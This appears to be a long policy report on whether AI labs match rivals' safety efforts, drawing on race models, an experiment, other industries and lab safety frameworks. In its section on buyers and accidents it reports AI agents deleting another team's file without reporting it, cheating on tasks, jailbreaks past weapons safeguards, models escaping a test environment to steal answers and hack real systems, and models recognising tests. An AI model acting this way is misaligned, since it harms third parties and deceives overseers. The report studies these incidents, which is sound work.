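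A common rule does better because no lab gives up its chance at the prize by delaying. When labs race, each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. If only one lab nearly stops, the reduction its rivals require falls only to about 0.076.

In Gan's model, if every lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs respond by racing faster, because extra safety makes speed less dangerous. They raise research from 50% to 75%, the most they can then devote to it. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Had research stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46% by the model's formulas, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits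 safety without limiting speed, to have little effect on the race.

All these numbers are illustrative. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and chooses κ to produce that share. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

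Rivals' responses depend most on the assumed size of the prize. With three labs, when one lab slows a little, its rivals also slow if the prize is slightly above half of the total value, but speed up if it is slightly below half. Gan assumes it is exactly half. The 50% target fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share of total value, so a larger prize with a less decisive head start would fit just as well. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether real labs would follow a small step towards caution.

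### Committing to spend more on safety

Caution can also mean moving money and staff from speed to safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of what the economists call doom. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

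An invented example with similar assumptions shows why. Two firms each split a fixed budget between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of causing a catastrophe equals the fraction of its budget it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firm. If there is a catastrophe, each firm loses 100, whoever causes it. In equilibrium, each firm spends 20% of its budget on speed and expects to earn 20, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%.

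Now firm 1 commits to spending only 10% on speed. If firm 2 stayed at 20%, firm 1's expected profit would fall by a third, to 13.3. But firm 2 now does best by cutting its own spending on speed to about 15.5%. This is because extra speed adds less to its chance of winning, losing to a careful rival is less dangerous, and its own carelessness matters more now that it is more likely to win. Once firm 2 adjusts, firm 1's expected profit is 22, higher than before the commitment, and the risk of catastrophe is about 13%.

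The commitment has to be binding, because once firm 2 has slowed, firm 1 would earn more by going back up to about 18%. If firm 2 expected this, it would have less reason to slow. A published intention to be careful is therefore a weaker commitment than a contract or a law that the firm can't easily undo.

This result is much more encouraging than Gan's example, where the careful lab loses a fifth of its payoff. In the two-firm example, the rival responds more strongly and the careful lab slows down less, whereas Gan's careful lab gives up almost all chance of winning. A lab might therefore gain from committing to moderate caution even if stopping would be ruinous.

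In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race riskier because it shifts spending towards speed. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Below that level, giving firms more resources can make the race safer, since they may spend enough of the increase on safety. These results are about the intensity of competition and don't determine how one firm responds to another's caution.

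The model also allows for a public project that puts safety before speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful. It would work much like a firm with a binding commitment, but no private company would have to accept the risk of losing.

### Releasing now or waiting for a rival to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) treats caution as a delay in release. Each of two firms chooses whether to release its AI system in the first period or test it internally and decide in the second whether to release it. If a system turns out to be unsafe after release, its maker pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market than one that follows. The two systems rely on similar technology, so evidence about the safety of one is also evidence about the other.

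Whether a rival's early release makes a firm hurry depends on how much the firm can learn by waiting. Choi and colleagues find that when a firm can learn more from internal testing than from its rival's release, the rival's early release gives it more reason to do the same. They call one result a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Both firms waiting and both releasing early can then be equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When tests are poor and the two technologies are closely related, a firm would rather wait and learn from its rival's release.

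A made-up example shows how poor tests can lead a firm to do the opposite of its rival. There is a 70% chance that both firms' systems are safe and a 30% chance that both are unsafe, and internal tests give no information about which is true. Releasing an unsafe system costs its maker $40 million. A safe system earns $10 million in the first year and the same in the second, but if only one firm releases late, the early firm earns $12 million in the second year and the late firm earns $8 million.

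| Firm's choice | Expected profit if the rival releases now | Expected profit if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2 million | $3.4 million |
| Wait | $5.6 million | 0 |

In this case, a firm becomes less cautious when its rival becomes more cautious. If the rival releases its system, the firm waits and learns from that release whether its own system is safe. If the rival waits, the firm would learn nothing by waiting too, so it releases.

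Now suppose internal tests are perfect, and a late firm earns $1 million in the second year while an early one earns $16 million. If the rival waits, the firm expects $7 million from waiting and $6.2 million from releasing, so it waits. If the rival releases, the firm expects $0.7 million from waiting and $2 million from releasing, so it releases. Each firm now does what its rival does, and both are better off when both wait than when both release.

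Better testing doesn't always prevent a race. If the early firm could earn $19 million in the second year instead of $16 million, each firm would release immediately whatever the other did, although both would earn more if they both waited. In the full model, a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the technologies become more similar. Better tests can make it more or less likely. If the chance that a system is unsafe is high enough, neither firm releases in the first period.

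Waiting may be rare in practice. Krieger found little sign of it among drug companies, and AI labs might not wait either if releasing first brings a large advantage.

### Pausing while a shared danger grows

The labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep it for the whole race. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, so one can pause, see what the other does and resume. Caution in their model means developing below maximum speed or pausing. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their future profits, and changes in the other firm's position don't lower that risk. The danger continues even during a pause, until safety knowledge catches up.

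Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' maximum speed. The effective hazard measures how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. Racing is an equilibrium if this hazard is at most (1−g)α, and holding back together is an equilibrium if it is at least (1−g)(α−β). With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the firms can race at hazards up to 1 and hold back at hazards of 0.5 or more, so at 0.9 either outcome is an equilibrium.

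In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two level firms at the safety threshold would each earn 0.40 for every unit of current profit by pacing themselves forever, and about 0.345 by racing forever. If one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing throughout and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make it race. If the leader instead expects the rival to hold back once they are level, the same slowdown leads to lasting restraint. The payoffs are identical in both cases, so we can't predict from them alone whether a rival would slow down too.

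Even in the cooperative case, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and only then slows down. Someone who watched only the catch-up period might wrongly conclude that the leader's caution had failed to spread. The follower also has a reason not to slow down earlier, because taking longer to catch up would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

Firms can sustain pacing more easily when safety knowledge advances faster, when disaster is more likely or when they care more about the future. But if capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because a pause would be long and dangerous anyway. If the risk of disaster is low enough, there is no equilibrium in which two evenly matched firms pace themselves at the safety threshold forever.

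Restraint is harder to sustain when labs can hide their progress. Suppose a lab releases new capabilities L months after developing them, and until then rivals can't see them and they earn nothing. A lab that secretly races while its rival moves at a fraction g of full speed can build a lead worth L × (1−g) months of full-speed progress before the rival notices. With g = ½ and a lag of six months, the lead is three months. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the formulas imply that pacing breaks down once the secret lead would raise the racing lab's profit by more than about 36% over what it would earn in an even race.

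When the risk is high enough, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag, although an equilibrium in which both race is still possible. When the risk is intermediate, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside the labs, such as the research organisation METR, could help by revealing internal progress sooner. In their model, a firm gains less from resuming the race if its rival sees this early enough to respond before the lead grows.

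### When openness backfires

Revealing progress may also provoke a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models caution as warning defenders about a dangerous capability so that they can protect against it. A lab can give such a warning only after it has seen verifiable evidence of the danger, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the lab is ahead.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab has made a breakthrough, and that labs with a breakthrough issue a warning 60% of the time, while other labs do so 20% of the time. After a warning, the rival should raise its estimate to about 56%. If it speeds up whenever the estimate passes 50%, the warning protects the public from one danger but also speeds up the race. Advanced labs have more to lose when rivals try to catch up, so in Ding's model they withhold warnings more often.

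Paying labs to report dangers produces more warnings, but in equilibrium each warning becomes more likely to make the rival accelerate. Letting labs report confidentially as well as publicly can reduce this response. So a regulator that wants defenders to know about a danger might do better to tell them privately, but if it wants labs to trust each other's restraint, it has a reason to make their progress visible.

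Gan also considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs together slow to the pace a common rule would set. This makes the industry as a whole far safer, but research by one lab now replaces research by another. In the main example, the three labs would use an average of 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. If one stopped completely, the other two could each move to 0.09%, and total progress would be the same. Further caution by one lab is therefore a perfect substitute for caution by the others. In practice, labs publish findings late and leave things out, so at least part of the race would remain.

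### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival's choices. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. In every round, each person chose Safe or Unsafe development after seeing the other's previous choices. Safe moved them one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

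Choosing Unsafe more often also raised a person's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had a setback could lose everything earned in the race. The rival's risk didn't change, so the experiment includes the pressure to keep up but leaves out the shared catastrophe in most of the models.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also predicted that a separate measure of people's appetite for risk would predict their choices, but it did not. They added the 10% treatment later.

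Further analysis, not planned in advance, suggests that participants copied their rivals. Among those who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival chose Safe would therefore choose it about 65% of the time after a rival chose Unsafe. This looks like strategic complementarity. The payments for each round can't explain it, because Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than Safe whatever the rival did. The explanation must be the prize or a wish to retaliate.

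The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both people had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out people's first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with participants who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

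Each player's current choice also depended on both players' earlier choices, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of the rival's last move. In a better test, an experimenter would secretly control one player and choose Safe or Unsafe at random. Even that would only show how individuals behave in a short game with small stakes, whereas a lab has a board, investors and several rivals, and can't always see which rivals are cutting back on safety.

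Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which people use one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival, or start Unsafe and then copy the rival. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90%. This suggests that copying can preserve either caution or carelessness, depending on how the race starts. But they chose the strategies after seeing how participants behaved, so the model's rough match with the data is not an independent test.

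### Assumptions that change the sign

| Assumption | Rivals become more cautious if | Rivals become less cautious, or don't follow, if |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and number of labs | There are few labs or the prize is very large | There are many labs and each keeps much of its value without winning |
| Size of the slowdown | One of three labs nearly stops and the prize exceeds its enterprise value | One lab slows slightly and the prize is less than three times that value |
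| Learning by waiting | Internal tests are informative and being late is costly | Tests are poor and a rival's release would reveal whether one's own system is safe |
| Expected response | Each lab expects restraint once they are level and can see the other's progress | Each expects the other to race, or can build a large secret lead |
| What caution reveals | Rivals learn about a danger they share | Rivals learn that the careful lab is ahead |

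The models also differ on who bears the losses from a disaster. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, concludes that a race stops only if the labs bear those losses, for example because legal liability is high enough to make waiting worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster already costs both firms all their future profits, yet they may still race. Making labs pay for harm to others would give them more reason to hold back together, but it wouldn't guarantee that one lab's restraint would lead others to hold back.

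Most race models assume that safety effort lowers a lab's chance of winning. But for everyday errors, safety may help a firm win customers, and Tsoy's model implies that a firm then responds to a safer rival by reducing its own safety effort. When a rival becomes more cautious, an AI lab could therefore do more to prevent catastrophes but less to prevent ordinary mistakes, or the reverse.

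## Which conditions that shaped safety in other industries hold for AI labs?

Race models differ on whether labs become more careful when a rival does, largely because their assumptions about prizes, tests and losses differ. Carmakers, airlines, drug makers and chemical companies have faced several versions of these conditions, so it helps to know which version AI labs face. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns labs' ratings, their accidents or the intensity of competition. It can suggest whether a condition makes labs more or less inclined to match a rival's safety effort, but it doesn't measure how much they respond.

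### Can buyers see and reward safety?

AI customers can look up safety ratings, as car buyers can. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's seven expert reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that a company's score doesn't certify how safely any one model performs in use, since it also reflects the company's governance and transparency.

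In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers the models themselves. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

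A single grade for each lab hides much of this variation. Google DeepMind ranked third of nine in the index, but two of its other models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. The tracker also tests whether people can trick a model into helping with weapons.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Attempts that got past chemical weapons safeguards | Attempts that got past biological weapons safeguards |
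|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Customers have an obvious reason to care about the cheating column, because the deleted file may be theirs. The other two columns mostly concern harm to strangers, and buyers could easily underestimate the risk from those numbers. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and about a 95% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's.

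Some customers would pay to have safeguards removed. Security researchers had complained for months that labs' limits on hacking made their ordinary work impossible, according to *硅谷模型厂正在比谁的Agent更能闯祸，背后全是营销剧本* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu.

Ratings affect labs' profits only if buyers act on them. An IIHS award raised a car model's sales by about 11%, but the index and the tracker don't record how customers respond to their ratings of AI companies and models. A researcher could look for a response by comparing business customers' use of a model just before and just after Gray Swan publishes a bad result for it. The model's abilities would be the same on both dates, so they couldn't explain a change in use.

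AI labs are most like carmakers when it comes to harms that someone measures and customers feel. For other harms, they are closer to makers of generic drugs, whose customers can't see quality and often couldn't act on it if they did. When customers can see how safe products are, a lab's safety effort responds to its rival's, but the response could go in either direction. A lab that loses sales to a safer rival has less reason to invest in safety, while a lab that wants to keep a certain safety gap between itself and its rival has a reason to raise or cut its effort when the rival does.

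People who want to misuse AI look for the weakest safeguards. When other labs strengthen theirs, more of these people turn to the lab that hasn't, as burglars turn to the house without an alarm. That lab then has more reason to strengthen its own safeguards, provided that it bears some of the losses from misuse.

Crash tests have an advantage over AI tests because a car can't recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic ran two newer models in a simulated copy of a scenario in which an earlier model had attacked real systems. The newer models took harmful actions less often than the earlier one, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that does well or badly in a test may therefore not behave the same way in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for labs to train for the test, but it doesn't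 stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

### Does one lab's accident hurt the others?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave the test environment, broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, according to Huxiu's *从OpenAI到Meta的连续“失控”* (2026).

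*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The company reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had entered or interacted with real organisations' systems. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Another scanned about 9,000 targets. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had misunderstood each other and left the models connected to the internet.

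On 5 August Meta confirmed that the same fault had led one of its models to break into another company's systems during a test by Irregular. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had also entered real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

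Anthropic's response is a clear example of a lab making a safety effort because of a rival's accident. It spent staff time on the review and suspended all hacking tests that could reach the public internet. But this is grade 2 evidence, and the underlying slope could be negative, meaning that a lab does less on safety when its rival does more. If OpenAI had been more careful and kept its models contained, Anthropic might have had no reason to do the review.

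A lab could easily miss such incidents without a warning from elsewhere. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, so if each case filled a single transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any. Airlines pool their reports because a single airline could likewise miss rare incidents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made their announcements within 16 days, like a cluster of car recalls. Carmakers in such clusters may have delayed reporting known defects until a rival announced a recall, but Anthropic and Meta had a more ordinary reason to report one after the other, since both had used Irregular's faulty test environment. One of the Huxiu commentaries also attributes OpenAI's case to that environment, but this is doubtful because the same commentary says OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown flaw.

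The accidents also raised the chance of new rules for every lab. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. But Huxiu reports that a proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, exempts what models do during safety tests, which is when these accidents happened. A lab that fears stricter rules wants its rivals to be careful, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. As with a shared reputation, this leads a lab to raise its safety effort when rivals raise theirs if the first accident is enough to bring in strict rules, and to cut it if politicians act only after several.

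Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI had few alternatives. Someone who moved to Anthropic on 22 July would have read about Anthropic's own break-ins on 30 July. This weakens the switching effect, so an accident hurts a lab less when its rivals have accidents too. That again pushes the slope upwards, towards labs raising or cutting safety effort together.

The chemical industry is the nearest match, because the public may not distinguish one lab from another. But the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people and gave buyers no reason to think better of Union Carbide's products, whereas a model that breaks into a real company may strike some buyers as impressively capable. Huxiu's commentary argues that the labs deliberately described their incidents this way, as models strong enough to escape rather than as badly run tests. Its evidence is the wording of three blog posts, not sales, and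 Anthropic did say that it took full responsibility. If the argument is even partly right, an accident that hurts nobody could win a lab customers, and would give labs less reason to take care than a plane crash or a recall gives companies in other industries.

### Who bears the loss?

Some of the harm from the 2026 incidents fell on the three organisations that were broken into, though Anthropic found no evidence that it lasted. Two of the three hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue over it. The incidents therefore resemble a chemical plant's routine emissions more than an explosion. Chemical companies did much less to prevent emissions, which cost them little, than to prevent explosions.

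Liability can even discourage a lab from looking for problems. Anthropic read its transcripts and found evidence that others might use against it in court. A lab that expected to pay for every problem it found, but no others, would have good reason to leave old transcripts unread.

The legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour, quoted by Huxiu, thinks the victims have a strong case. Ghappour believes that a company can't use a tool capable of hacking and then deny responsibility for the result, and that switching off the safeguards could strengthen a negligence claim. The security researcher Bruce Schneier asks how the incidents differ from the 1988 computer worm, whose student author became the first person convicted under the US computer fraud law.

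Negligence law could make safety a strategic complement, because courts often consider an industry's usual practice when they decide whether a firm was careless. If most labs cut their test environments off from the internet, a lab that didn't would look more negligent and so have more to lose in court. A lab would also find it easier to defend lax testing if all its rivals' testing was lax.

No lab could pay for the harm from a true catastrophe. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion and a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. Cutting the chance of that disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 billion to the world but only $500 million to the lab, because the lab can't lose more than it's worth. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the lab won't pay for it. Higher damages wouldn't change this, since the lab would already be bankrupt.

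Insurance helps only up to the policy's limit. An insurer that covered $5 billion of the harm would save an average of $5 million from the same precaution, so it couldn't offer a larger discount. An insurer that covered several labs might still require the same tests from all of them, which would be another common cause of similar behavior that could look like imitation.

The cap on losses lowers every lab's safety effort, but it doesn't determine whether a lab raises or cuts that effort when a rival does more. The risk of a shared catastrophe can make the lab raise it. Suppose a precaution would be worth $500 million to a lab if its rival posed no risk. If the rival has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would also wipe out the lab, the precaution is worth only $400 million, because the lab has an 80% chance of surviving to benefit from it. If the rival's risk falls to 10%, the precaution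 is worth $450 million. The labs' safety efforts are then complements, as they are for airlines that exchange unscreened bags.

This effect holds only if the lab pays for the precaution in advance. In Gan's race model, the precaution instead lowers the lab's chance of winning a future prize, and the effect disappears.

The chemical industry again comes closest to AI, since most of Bhopal's victims were neither customers nor shareholders. But other US chemical companies' shares soon recovered, whereas the AI disasters that worry people most could destroy the other labs too.

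### How large is the reward for being first?

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 16,215 protein structures from a public database that scores each one on objective measures of quality, such as resolution. They used each protein's known characteristics to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure, then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

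Teams raced each other for about 10% of the promising proteins and 6% of the unpromising ones. They finished the promising ones in roughly 19 months, about two and a half months sooner than the unpromising ones. The structures they produced for the promising proteins were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Promising proteins might also be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many proteins as possible and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Quality was also lower for promising proteins in these groups, but the gap was 0.4 standard deviations smaller than among other researchers. That difference is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the harm done by competition, and they consider it conservative.

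In one survey, researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine finishing a project. Those told that another team was very probably working on the same thing expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that probably nobody else was. An index of the checks they planned before submitting their papers was only 3.4% lower in the first group, which suggests that much of the six-month difference wouldn't come from skipping checks altogether. An AI lab that speeds up a release may likewise have dropped less testing than the shorter schedule suggests.

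The prize doesn't need to be enormous to cause this. Hill and Stein's earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams that lost a race got less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

This is grade 4 evidence about the intensity of competition, and the scientists couldn't see how careful their rivals were. An invented example shows what the same incentives imply for the slope. Another month of checks would raise the value of a team's result by 2 points, and coming second would lower it by 30. If a rival has a 10% chance of publishing in that month, waiting loses 3 points on average, so the team publishes now. If the rival slows down and the chance falls to 5%, waiting loses only 1.5 points, so the team does the checks, which makes care a complement in this example.

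A very large reward for being first can stop a team from slowing down when its rival does. If a team loses 100 points by coming second, waiting carries an expected loss of 10 points before the rival slows and 5 afterwards, and the team publishes at once in both cases. In Gan's model, a large prize may have the opposite effect, because a catastrophe would also deprive labs of the prize. So a huge prize makes labs ignore a rival's caution if they mainly fear losing the race, but it may make them follow if they also fear losing the prize in a disaster.

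It isn't clear how much an AI lab gains by being first. Gray Swan's tracker lists five models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A lab that is beaten on one release can soon try again, unlike a scientist whose rival has published a protein's structure first, so competition over individual releases is less severe than the scientists' race. But some labs expect the first company to build much more capable AI to gain a lasting advantage, and they act on that expectation. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of them cited competitors.

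Of the four industries, drug development is the most like AI, since a firm that comes second loses sales and time under patent. But regulators require every new drug to have its own trials, which limits how much a drug company can rush. The biologists had no such regulator, and other teams later made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. If a model gives bad advice, an AI lab can likewise correct that in the next version, but it can't undo help the model has already given someone with a weapon.

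### Can labs share what they learn about safety?

Labs already share some safety knowledge by publishing it. Any lab can read Anthropic's account of its incidents and run a similar simulation on its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, offers a more private channel. In March 2025 it announced an agreement on sharing information between members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public.

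None of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index is on that list of members. The chemical industry had a similar problem with Responsible Care, which most firms never joined. AI companies that aren't members can still use whatever the members publish, but they don't get the private warnings.

Knowledge shared by one lab can lead others to raise or cut their own safety effort, as happens among airlines and drug makers. If one lab had checked Irregular's test environment in the spring and told the others about the fault, Meta and Anthropic wouldn't have needed to find it themselves. They would have spent less on checks and been safer. OpenAI's announcement instead increased spending, because it led Anthropic to search its own records.

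Airlines have less to lose by sharing safety information than AI labs do, though they are the industry labs would most like to resemble in this respect. An airline that explains why a warning system failed doesn't help its rivals win passengers. A lab that explains why its model misbehaved may reveal how it built the model, and a description of how to get past its safeguards helps attackers as well as other labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

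Competition law also limits what labs can do together. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, expects most safety collaborations to pass this second test but thinks that uncertainty discourages labs from collaborating. The US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer rules. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 covered only models that were already public, possibly because the labs feared attracting regulators' attention.

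Antitrust law poses the greatest obstacle to what may be the most useful form of cooperation, an agreement among several labs to stop developing a dangerous kind of model. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, which is a classic antitrust offence. A US law gives joint research some protection and limits the damages that courts can award, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary pauses after specific warning signs, or an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

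A company can ask the Department of Justice to review a planned collaboration in advance, so labs don't have to wait for Congress to clarify how antitrust law applies to them. Felstead considers this process onerous. Still, a lab that says antitrust law keeps it from cooperating but never asks for a review may not be trying very hard to cooperate.

A lab that decides on its own to slow down because a rival has done so is not making an agreement. Felstead suggests that even a public promise to stop competing might be legal if it is purely unilateral. Antitrust law is therefore a small obstacle if labs would follow a careful rival anyway, but a much larger one if they would take advantage of a rival's caution, because they would then need an agreement to hold each other back.

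## Do AI labs copy one another's safety policies?

AI labs have copied parts of one another's safety frameworks. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and four of its main rivals had their own within 17 months.

Safety frameworks are promises, so they are only indirect evidence of safety effort. But some include clauses on what the lab will do if its rivals are less careful, or more careful, than it is. No carmaker, airline, drug maker or chemical company discussed so far has published anything as close to a description of how its safety effort would depend on its rivals'.

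### Five frameworks in 17 months

The idea of frontier AI safety policies came from outside the labs. METR introduced it in 2023, and twelve AI developers eventually published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Lab | First framework | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | METR's proposal |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (trial version) | METR's proposal |
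| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul the same month |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Deadline agreed in Seoul |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Deadline agreed in Seoul |

Anthropic (2026) says that it hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The order of events is consistent with the other two labs following Anthropic, but also with all three taking up METR's proposal at different speeds.

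A shared deadline explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's frameworks better than imitation does. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five labs in the table, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before it opened, Google DeepMind released a second version of its own on 4 February, and xAI published a draft on the opening day. Google DeepMind described the Seoul commitments as an important step towards common standards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The dates alone could make it look as if the three labs were reacting to one another.

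California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act then led labs to write down how they manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic has one too.

These common causes partly overlap with imitation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that all three sets of rules built on the labs' voluntary frameworks. Anthropic's policy may therefore have changed its rivals' behaviour by giving governments something to require. One lab's caution would then have affected the others, but this would not show whether labs raise or cut their safety effort in response to a rival's, because the rivals would be responding to the law.

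### Borrowed wording

The contents of the frameworks are better evidence of copying than the dates. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require two internal reports before a release, one on what a model can do and one on whether the safeguards are adequate. Six months later, OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its new capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's. In another footnote, OpenAI credited Meta's framework as a partial source of the criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track.

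Meta announced the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. Its four criteria are almost the same as four of OpenAI's five, and both lists include the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable". In the same document, Meta promises a "model spec", a term OpenAI was already using for a public description of how its models should behave. Google lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks among the sources that informed its own.

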